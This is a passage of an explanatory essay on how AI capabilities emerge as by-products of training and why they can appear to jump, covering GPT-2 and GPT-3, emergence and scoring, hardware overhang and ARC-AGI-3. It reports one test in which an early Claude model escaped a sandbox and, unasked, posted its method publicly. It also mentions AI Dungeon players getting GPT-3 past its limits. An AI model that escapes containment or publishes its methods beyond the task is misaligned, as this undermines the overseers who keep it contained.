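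The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, came from research on machine translation at Google. Most earlier translation systems were recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so they couldn't process the tenth word until they had processed the ninth. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed this dependence. For each word, the transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and blends in information from them in proportion. During training it can do this for all the words of a sentence at once, which suits a GPU.

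"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the Transformer, a model that set a single-model record for translating English into French after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. It scored 41.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The team also used the design to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, so they had some interest in generality, but they presented it mainly as a better way to translate that took less computing to train.

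The AI company OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, on text that people had written for other readers. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers collected a large and varied set of decent writing. They followed every link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned a score of at least three from other users. This gave them about 45 million links and, after they removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest, some eight million documents. Reddit's voters had been choosing training data without knowing it, and the researchers thank them in the paper, along with everyone who wrote the text.

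AI is no longer built on hardware borrowed from other uses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company co-designed that coding model for an Nvidia data-centre system. Borrowed hardware therefore explains how the field began better than how it advances now.

### Why predicting the next word teaches other things

During training, a language model reads text and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) If the model gave the actual next word probability p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Training lowers the total penalty over a huge amount of text.

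Suppose the text reads: "Anna put her key in the red tin and went out. Tom moved it to the blue tin. When Anna came home, she looked for her key in the red tin." How well the model predicts the second "red" depends on what it has kept track of.

| What the model keeps track of | Probability of "red" | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which words usually follow "in the" | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| Which tins the story has mentioned | 0.5 | 1.0 |
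| Where the key is now | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| What Anna has seen | 0.9 | 0.15 |

Representing what Anna believes reduces the model's penalty, even though nobody explicitly trained it to do so. The same is true of any other process that shapes text. The rules of French help predict a French novel, a reviewer's opinion helps predict the rest of the review, and arithmetic helps predict the last line of a receipt.

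However, the penalty depends only on the prediction, so any method that gives the right probability does equally well. A model might have learned a rule of thumb that characters look for things where they left them, which would fail in a story where Anna watches Tom through the window. The pressure to track Anna's knowledge is also weak, because doing so saves only 0.85 bits over remembering the tins, on one word out of thirty. A small network can usually reduce its penalty more by using its limited parameters for spelling, grammar and common phrases, while a large one has room to track Anna's knowledge as well.

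Radford and colleagues gave a more formal version of the argument. One can write a translation exercise as a string of text containing an instruction to translate, then an English passage, then its French equivalent. A model that predicted all such strings as well as possible would also predict the French part as well as possible, so it would be an ideal translator. No training run produces such a perfect predictor. In small preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that sufficiently large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than models trained on them directly.

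### The sentiment neuron

An early demonstration was OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), published two years before GPT-2. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics cards. Without adjusting the network further, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal values, using sentences from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. The classifier got 91.8 per cent of sentences right on a standard test, compared with 90.2 per cent for the previous best system, which combined thirty models. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat every earlier result.

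With so few examples, the classifier worked best when the researchers penalised it for relying on many units, which suggested that only a few of them mattered. They checked how much each unit contributed and found one that tracked sentiment as the network read. On a set of longer film reviews, that unit alone distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value and had the network write, it produced positive reviews, and at a negative value it produced mostly complaints, with a few cheerful sentences.

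Tracking sentiment helps a network predict the characters in a review, because a reviewer who starts by describing a broken handle will probably keep complaining, and complaints have their own vocabulary. A single number that records the reviewer's mood therefore improves many later predictions.

This was a by-product of the training, but it was only partly unplanned. The three researchers chose product reviews because they wanted a representation of sentiment. They were unsure whether an objective as low-level as predicting characters would lead to high-level concepts at all. The discovery they reported was that a single unit represented sentiment.

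The network was also much weaker outside its own subject, product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, it did slightly worse than a linear classifier that used short word sequences. The researchers noted that product reviews have little to do with hospitality or atmosphere. The network also did poorly at judging how closely two descriptions of pictures or videos were related.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

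In developing GPT-2, Radford and colleagues drew partly on the sentiment result and set out to get many abilities in the same way. They chose varied text to avoid making assumptions about the tasks in advance. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks that people perform in its training text, because doing so would help it predict that text. They trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them without any training on the tasks themselves.

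| Task | What followed the text or examples in the prompt | Largest model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A cue for an answer | 55 out of 100 | People: about 89 |
| Summaries of news articles | "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences: 21.0; best trained system: 32.8 |
| French to English | A new French sentence | 11.5 BLEU | Best system that learned without paired translations: 33.5 |
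| English to French | A new English sentence | 5 BLEU | Word-by-word substitution: slightly better |
| Factual questions | A new question | 4.1% correct | Smallest model: at most 1.0% |

Most of GPT-2's scores were poor, and the team said that its performance without task training was far from usable. But nobody had trained it to do any of these tasks. Its reading score matched or beat three of four systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. People often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a summary. Without it GPT-2's summary score fell by 6.4 points, so the model had learned what kind of text usually follows it. The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, answered 14 out of 100 correctly and gave himself credit for three more that he felt he should have got.

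GPT-2's developers expected it to pick up tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, but they were surprised that it could translate French into English. They had deliberately filtered non-English pages out of its training text. When they searched what remained, they found about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes, much of it incidental, such as a quotation followed by its translation in an English article. That was enough for the model to learn to translate crudely.

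Such scores can make an ability look deeper than it is. The team inspected GPT-2's answers to questions about passages and found that the model often used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the text.

GPT-2's testers had put a few example translations in the prompt, the text that a user gives a model to continue. OpenAI built its next model around this technique. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. The researchers tested it on each task with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100. Its parameters stayed fixed during these tests, so anything it learned from the examples lasted only as long as the prompt.

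Next-word prediction also rewards learning a rule from examples in the text. If a page lists "bread, pain; cheese, fromage; milk," a good guess at the next word requires noticing that the second word of each pair is the French for the first. The web is full of lists, tables and exercises that follow a rule without stating it. Across 42 benchmarks, GPT-3's scores rose steadily with model size when it was given only an instruction, and faster when it was also given several examples.

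GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt was a by-product of its training objective, but by 2020 it was also the main subject of the experiment. OpenAI's researchers made the model as large as they did to test a hypothesis about this ability. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that developers can get an ability without making it part of the training objective, but only weak evidence that the results surprise them.

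### A structure inside the model

The sentiment unit held one concept. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported something much more general in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neuroscientists have proposed that the human brain has a "global workspace" that makes a small part of its activity available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses, while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives posture and breathing as examples of automatic activity, and a plan to go shopping as an example of activity that people can describe and control.

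To look for something similar in a language model, the team built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in which each entry, ∂y/∂h, is how much an output y changes for a small change in an internal value h. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool averages the effect of internal activity on the model's eventual output over many contexts. If a pattern of activity makes the word "bridge" more likely later on, whatever the text is about, the pattern represents "bridge" as something the model is ready to say. The patterns the tool finds make up what the team calls the J-space, which lies in a band of the model's middle layers. The team reported that the J-space had all five properties they expected of a workspace.

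The result is unusually relevant to the by-product view because a workspace is a general mechanism rather than one more skill. Good's designers would have had to invent such a mechanism. The training objective contains no term for one. The transformer's design does make one easier to form, since each layer reads from a common set of numbers and adds its results to it. Engineers supplied this shared channel, and training appears to have given different parts of it different roles.

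The evidence so far comes from Anthropic's researchers studying their own company's models. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, offer an outside view in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), but they wrote it while exchanging questions with Jack Lindsey, a senior researcher on the Anthropic paper, which changed partly in response. The question of consciousness in their title does not need an answer here, because a structure can be useful and unplanned whether or not the system that has it is conscious.

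### Hacking skills from training in programming

An important recent example comes from computer security. In December 2025 a group of programmers published three vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in React, a widely used tool for building websites. OpenAI reported in its post on GPT‑5.2‑Codex that a security engineer, Andrew MacPherson, had found them while using an earlier model, GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, to study a different flaw. He had first simply asked the model to identify that flaw, and when this failed he switched to prompting it many times. OpenAI had not yet trained any model directly to find vulnerabilities.

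Four months later Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was so good at this work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the model found, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic attributed the model's abilities to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that it can use tools to work through a long task in many steps. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on any security tasks.

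In its system card, a document on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview reproduced known vulnerabilities in 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 per cent for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The difference was larger for exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs).

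Skill at fixing bugs could lead to skill at hacking, because both require working out what a program will do with input its author did not expect. But the hacking ability is "untrained" only in a limited sense. Language models learn from huge collections of text that normally include security manuals, bug reports and explanations of past attacks, so their training covers hacking even if nobody set them exercises in it. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's explanation largely on trust, because the cyber chapter of its system card gives test scores but does not describe the training behind them.

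People who measured AI models' hacking skills could expect them to improve, but not necessarily as much or as soon as they did. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked these skills since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims independently and found a major advance in writing exploits.

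Training to complete tasks can also change a model's conduct in unintended ways. During a test, a researcher simulated a user who told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic concluded that such incidents reflected attempts to finish the task by unwanted means rather than a hidden goal.

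### Abilities that developers train for directly

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning as well as prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, for example from a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. If an attempt earns reward R and the average reward is b, the procedure moves the model's parameters in proportion to R − b, in the direction that makes that attempt more likely. Above-average attempts therefore become more common, and below-average ones become rarer.

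In next-word prediction, the text determines what there is to learn, and developers find out afterwards what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning is much closer to a plan. Developers have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, so they can usually name the ability they want before training starts.

OpenAI described GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which it released in February 2026, as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, though it did not specify the method. The model scored 77.6 per cent on a set of security challenges. Its two predecessors had scored 67.4 and 67.7 per cent without that training, so OpenAI's models could already solve about two-thirds of the challenges before the company aimed at the skill. The ten-point gain cannot all be credited to the direct training, because the new model also improved by 13 points on a test of command-line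 work and by 26 on a test of operating a desktop computer.

The Mythos case is also less of an accident in this light. If Anthropic's explanation is right, hacking was a by-product of coding and reasoning, which the company was deliberately trying to improve. The step from coding to hacking is much shorter than the step from predicting web pages to translating French, and so easier to foresee. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported results from a series of exploit-writing tests as a routine part of release. The company's staff are therefore unlikely to be surprised when a new model can write exploits, whether or not the company trains for that ability.

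### Generality as the aim

A critic of the by-product view could accept all these cases and reply that the developers were aiming for generality from the start. Radford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they wanted to "move towards more general systems". Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model, and OpenAI presented GPT‑5.3‑Codex as a step towards a single general-purpose agent. On this account, GPT-2's developers did not plan for it to learn French in particular, but they were trying to build a system with a wide range of abilities.

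The reply works well for the models, which all came from organisations trying to make language models more capable. Some of these companies say openly that machine intelligence is their goal. The 2017 review model came closest to a narrow project, and it excelled at reviews but struggled with most other text. That is one small model from nine years ago, but it suggests that training a system on one kind of material for one purpose is unlikely to produce general intelligence by mistake. The reply works less well for the ingredients, since gamers and Reddit users had no such aim, though somebody still had to combine their chips and writing on purpose.

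Generality, though, is too broad an aim to help builders much in predicting what they will get. Someone who wants a model to do everything has in a sense planned every ability it turns out to have, but still may not know which will come next or how strong it will be. The GPT-2 team intended its model to pick up tasks but did not expect it to learn French. Anthropic set out to build a better programmer and ended up with a model it was unwilling to release to the public. These developers resemble the researchers in Vinge's joke more than the people running his innocent experiment, since they wanted success and were unsure what form it would take. But their earlier models were far from catatonic, as Opus 4.6 could already find flaws in Firefox and occasionally exploit one.

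## Why capability can appear to jump

A tester who gave Claude Opus 4.6 only ten tries at exploiting the Firefox flaws would probably have recorded a score of zero, and would later have thought that Mythos Preview's ability appeared suddenly. The improvement was large, but the tester would have missed its early part.

Capability can appear to jump when it crosses a threshold, which may lie in the model or only in how people score it. It can also appear to jump when people find a way to use abilities that existing hardware or models could already support. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Vinge's argument depends on a threshold, and his premise that hardware would get ahead of software also implies an overhang.

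### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plots models' scores against their training compute. On an emergent task, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it. Extending the flat line through the small models' scores would not predict this rise.

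| Task | Model family | Parameters at which it clearly beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers to questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

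GPT-3's developers mistook flat results on the last task for a sign that making the model bigger would not help. Their largest model did no better than guessing when they gave it one example. They suggested that the network's design or the objective of predicting the next word might be at fault, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google kept the general design, made the model bigger, and got a score well above chance.

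The thresholds in the table can differ between models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 did no better than guessing at 175 billion parameters, PaLM succeeded at 62 billion, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Following written instructions at first seemed to require a model of 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon achieved it with 11 billion. A forecaster therefore can't look up the size at which an ability will appear, even if some model already has it.

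Wei and colleagues found few convincing explanations for the thresholds. One possibility is that a task with many sequential steps needs a network with enough layers to carry them out. A shallower network would then fail however long it trained, and the threshold would be a real property of the model.

### A predictable average and unpredictable parts

In the same year, researchers at Anthropic contrasted these surprises with a model's loss, which developers can forecast very well. Loss is the model's average penalty in next-word prediction. Developers forecast it with a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the model's size, data and compute. A simple one is loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in parameters would multiply the loss by about 0.79. With such a formula, a developer can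 calculate roughly what loss a very expensive model will reach before paying to train it.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that predicting a model's overall performance does not tell the developer what the model will be able to do. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. A series of Google models that wrote short programs barely improved as they grew a hundredfold, then went from solving 6 per cent of problems to 13 per cent when their size doubled.

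They compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than any one day's. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so the model can improve greatly at arithmetic with almost no effect on its average loss.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because a company knows that spending more will produce a better model on average. The company can therefore plan the project carefully without knowing which abilities the model will have.

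### When the score makes the jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

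For the same models, the average number of correct steps per task may rise gradually from 16 to nearly 20 of 20, while the number of completed tasks stays near zero at first and then jumps. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. With a step accuracy of 0.80, a model completes about one task in 87, so it has a 56 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 tasks.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps come from how answers are scored. It assumes that loss falls smoothly as models grow, following a scaling law, so the chance of getting a single token (a word or piece of a word) right rises smoothly too. If an answer gets credit only when all L of its tokens are right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply.

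"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in capability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. When each answer was marked simply right or wrong, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same answers were marked by how many tokens would have to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, scores improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under right-or-wrong marking.

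Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to other developers' models, so they analysed published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported there came from two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose a question has two options and, as models grow, the probability they give to the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. The multiple-choice scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the penalty is instead the squared gap between the probability and 1, it falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar change for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose in image-recognition networks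 by giving credit only for whole sets of images with no mistakes.

A rough calculation with the three-digit sums suggests how much of that jump comes from the scoring. If an answer has three digits and a model is equally likely to get each one right, its chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of its score. That chance was therefore below 0.22 for the smallest models, about 0.43 at 13 billion parameters and about 0.93 at 175 billion. The rise is still steep, but it took place over a thirteen-fold increase in size, and a tester who scored single digits would have seen it under way.

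Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement, and they checked six of their tasks using the loss on the right answer. The loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary score was still flat, but this finding did not let them predict the size at which the ordinary score would rise.

Despite their title, Schaeffer and colleagues also said they were not claiming that large models cannot have emergent abilities. They discussed a rival hypothesis under which some jumps are real. It holds that training text involves many separate small skills, that a network either learns each one or does not, and that larger networks learn more of them. A network would become able to do a task that needs several of these skills when it learned the last one. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the rescoring had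 fully ruled out emergence.

### What users care about

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, considers the argument from the user's side. A company that needs a working program gets little from a model that writes 19 correct steps and one fatal error. If the model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from about one in eight to about four in five. The company could then decide quite suddenly to hand the job over, even though nothing sudden happened in the model. The paper also warns that after a jump, researchers can usually find some smooth measure that was rising all along, but they may not have known beforehand which measure to watch.

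The two sides are partly discussing different things. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's score can jump without a jump in the model itself, while DeepMind argues that the jump in score can still matter. Vinge's claim that the researchers themselves would be surprised depends on whether they had a smooth measure beforehand and knew how to use it to predict success at the task.

### Predicting jumps from smoother measures

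Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to find such measures. They fed a weaker model solutions that stronger AI models had written to a set of problems, and recorded how well it predicted each next token, for example whether the token in the solution was among its five most likely guesses. A model that can't solve a problem can still get better or worse at predicting someone else's solution, so its score on this measure can change while its score on the problems is still at chance. If Vinge's researchers had used such a measure, their earlier models might not have looked catatonic.

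The team applied the method to OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had published copies saved at many points in training. Using only the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On one test of common sense, all the methods fitted the early data well, but the forecast from loss was off by 9 points and the team's by 0.3.

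That is an improvement, but it falls short of what a builder of machine intelligence would need. The forecasts covered a single training run of one small model on fairly easy tests. The team did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems or on long tasks with tools. Their method gave the closest forecast on only five of the ten tests. It also requires choosing among 80 candidate measures, none of which worked best in every case. The team chose by checking which candidate had extrapolated well within the early data, which partly answers the objection about hindsight. Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of formulas fitted to scores on particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

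Some researchers still report jumps that persist under better measurement. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures of a small model, such as the length of its words and the growth of its vocabulary. None of these measures has a pass mark, so scoring can't have created the changes. However, a sudden change in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a sudden gain in a useful ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a reported jump persists under a different score, under different prompts, and when easy and hard questions are separated. It also suggests checking whether the large model does the task by a mechanism that the small one lacks. Few claims of emergence have been tested in all four ways.

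Progress averaged over many tests is much steadier, as combined indexes like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) show. But Ganguli and colleagues had found that particular abilities can change abruptly even when the average improves steadily.

### Hardware waiting for an idea

Overhang can produce a sudden arrival even if ability rises smoothly with every improvement to a program. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They started from a claim by several AI researchers that hardware as powerful as the brain will soon be cheap, and that software for human-level AI will follow within about two decades of that.

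Sandberg, summarising the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), questioned the second step. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He thought the real obstacle might be a series of rare ideas, each dependent on the one before, in which case ten thousand people working for a year probably couldn't do what a thousand could do in ten years.

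He then reasoned that if hardware is the obstacle, the first machine intelligence will run on about the largest computer anyone can afford, and its builders will have little computing power left to run more. If ideas are the obstacle, hardware will keep improving past the required level, and when the last idea comes, its discoverers can run many copies straight away.

The size of the jump depends on how long the missing idea lags behind the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) estimated that the computing power of the leading machines grows about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the world's largest computer is just powerful enough to run one machine intelligence, but the idea needed to build it comes five years later. By then the largest computer is 2.5⁵, or about 98, times as powerful, so the builders can go from no copies to about 98 in a day. If the idea had been ready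 when the hardware was, they would have had two copies after nine months and 98 after five years. A ten-year wait would allow about 9,500 copies.

The builders could also run fewer copies faster. Salamon (2011) noted that brains run at a fixed speed, whereas a program can move to faster hardware as soon as that hardware exists. The example assumes that the discoverers can use the largest machine, and that someone keeps paying for larger machines during the wait, which Vinge gave reasons to doubt in a 2007 talk.

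By Shulman and Sandberg's argument, a late arrival is also harder to foresee, because hardware trends no longer predict its date. Sandberg imagined the right ideas coming together after a long run of disappointing performance. He concluded that it is hard to make a consistent case that machine intelligence will arrive both late and smoothly. He wrote that most societies would be unprepared for a late and sudden arrival and would have little time to make the machines safe.

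AI has not developed quite as either branch of the argument assumes. Scaling laws let developers turn extra compute into better models almost as soon as they can buy it, so little suitable hardware has sat unused for lack of ideas. That makes the hardware branch, in which machine intelligence arrives less abruptly, seem closer to the truth. But Sandberg assumed that builders who can barely make one machine intelligence won't have the resources for many, and this doesn't hold for programs that learn, because training them takes far more computing than running them.

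Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train PaLM. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so with 540 billion parameters PaLM read about 770 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. If training had lasted three months, the same computers could in principle have spent the next three months running some 29,000 copies, each writing ten tokens a second. Memory speed would lower the number in practice. PaLM was far from machine intelligence, but a company that trained one this way would have thousands of copies almost immediately, even if there had been no delay between the hardware and the idea.

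### Getting more from a finished model

A finished model can have its own overhang. Suppose someone adds a program that checks each step of a model's work in the 20-step task and catches half of its errors. Without any retraining, accuracy on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the model completes 36 per cent of tasks instead of 12.

Prompts can also make capability appear to jump. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting on mathematical problems only in models of around 100 billion parameters. A developer who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and the larger model's ability would have gone unused until somebody tried again. Other techniques showed the same pattern. For example, training on examples of instructions made models of 8 billion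 parameters or fewer worse but improved the large ones.

The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 to play fantasy stories. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players found inputs that made it discuss any subject. With an overhang of this kind, users can discover a model's capabilities before its builders do. Google DeepMind's paper considers the case where someone outside the laboratory finds a technique that greatly improves models already on sale. Every user could then gain new capabilities at once, none of which the developer had tested for safety.

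### A benchmark that went from under 1 per cent to 99.9

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is useful for comparing these explanations, because scores on it rose faster in 2026 than on almost any other test. ARC Prize, a non-profit, released it in March. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Software called a harness shows the model the state of the game and passes the model's moves back to the game.

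| When (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Standard | 54.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

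The March figure comes from ARC Prize's April revision of its paper. At launch the best score was 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The June score is from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the 24 July record is from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

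With the harness held constant, better models account for much of the rise in scores. On the standard harness at high effort, Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, and Astra scored 54.8 per cent six weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 had also begun to translate the games into algebraic notation, which the testers had not seen before.

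Someone following the scores would not have expected Opus 5's result. The best score had tripled between March and June, and another tripling by late July would have brought it to 4.5 per cent, but Opus 5 scored nearly seven times that.

**The surrounding software.** GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI's researchers, since the same model had solved hard mathematical problems and finished a *Pokémon* game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, Sol's score on ARC Prize's published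 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without retraining, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

The same kind of change raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent on games that ARC Prize keeps back, and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent depending on the effort setting. With OpenAI's context management, it never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that this proves the software mattered more than the reasoning.

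That goes too far if it means that the software alone produced the improvement. OpenAI's settings brought Sol to 38.3 per cent, and similar settings brought Astra close to 100, so most of the gap between those two scores must come from the model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, on the published games. But TNW is right about the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8, because that improvement came partly from a change of harness.

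Outsiders can also draw out such capability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, by Jens Lehmann and two colleagues, that scored 100 per cent on the published games in an entry dated 29 July. Tycho lets a model build and test a working simulation of each game, and plan with it. Five days earlier, models on the standard harness had together solved only six of the 25 published games. Tycho's score is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games, because anyone can study the published ones in advance.

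François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has tried to distinguish fair from unfair help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that this makes models from different companies harder to compare.

ARC Prize scores players by how few actions they need compared with a human baseline, which it set by testing about 500 members of the public. Solving a game inefficiently earns only part of the credit, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. Reports often compare the models' scores with 100 per cent instead, because people can solve all of the games. The gap between people and models in March was therefore smaller than this comparison suggests, though still very large.

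The rule also gives little credit for early progress. Opus 4.8 got through some early levels before committing to a wrong goal, and scored 1.5 per cent. In one game, no leading model on the standard harness got past the first level, while Sol with OpenAI's settings finished all six. A tester who counted correct guesses about the rules might have seen a more gradual rise. However, scoring can't explain why Astra did better than Opus 5, because ARC Prize scored both the same way.

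Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected that a model might solve a game in their test but would need many more actions than a person. Instead, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The researchers concluded that progress on a game is closer to all or nothing: once a model has learned how the game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They called Astra a step change in capability but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

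## Intelligence arising from networks rather than from one machine

ARC-AGI-3 scores one player at a time. Such a test would miss machine intelligence that belonged to a network of machines, or of machines and people, if no single member was especially capable. This kind of intelligence could arrive without anyone planning it, because everyone involved could be working on something else.

### Vinge's waking networks

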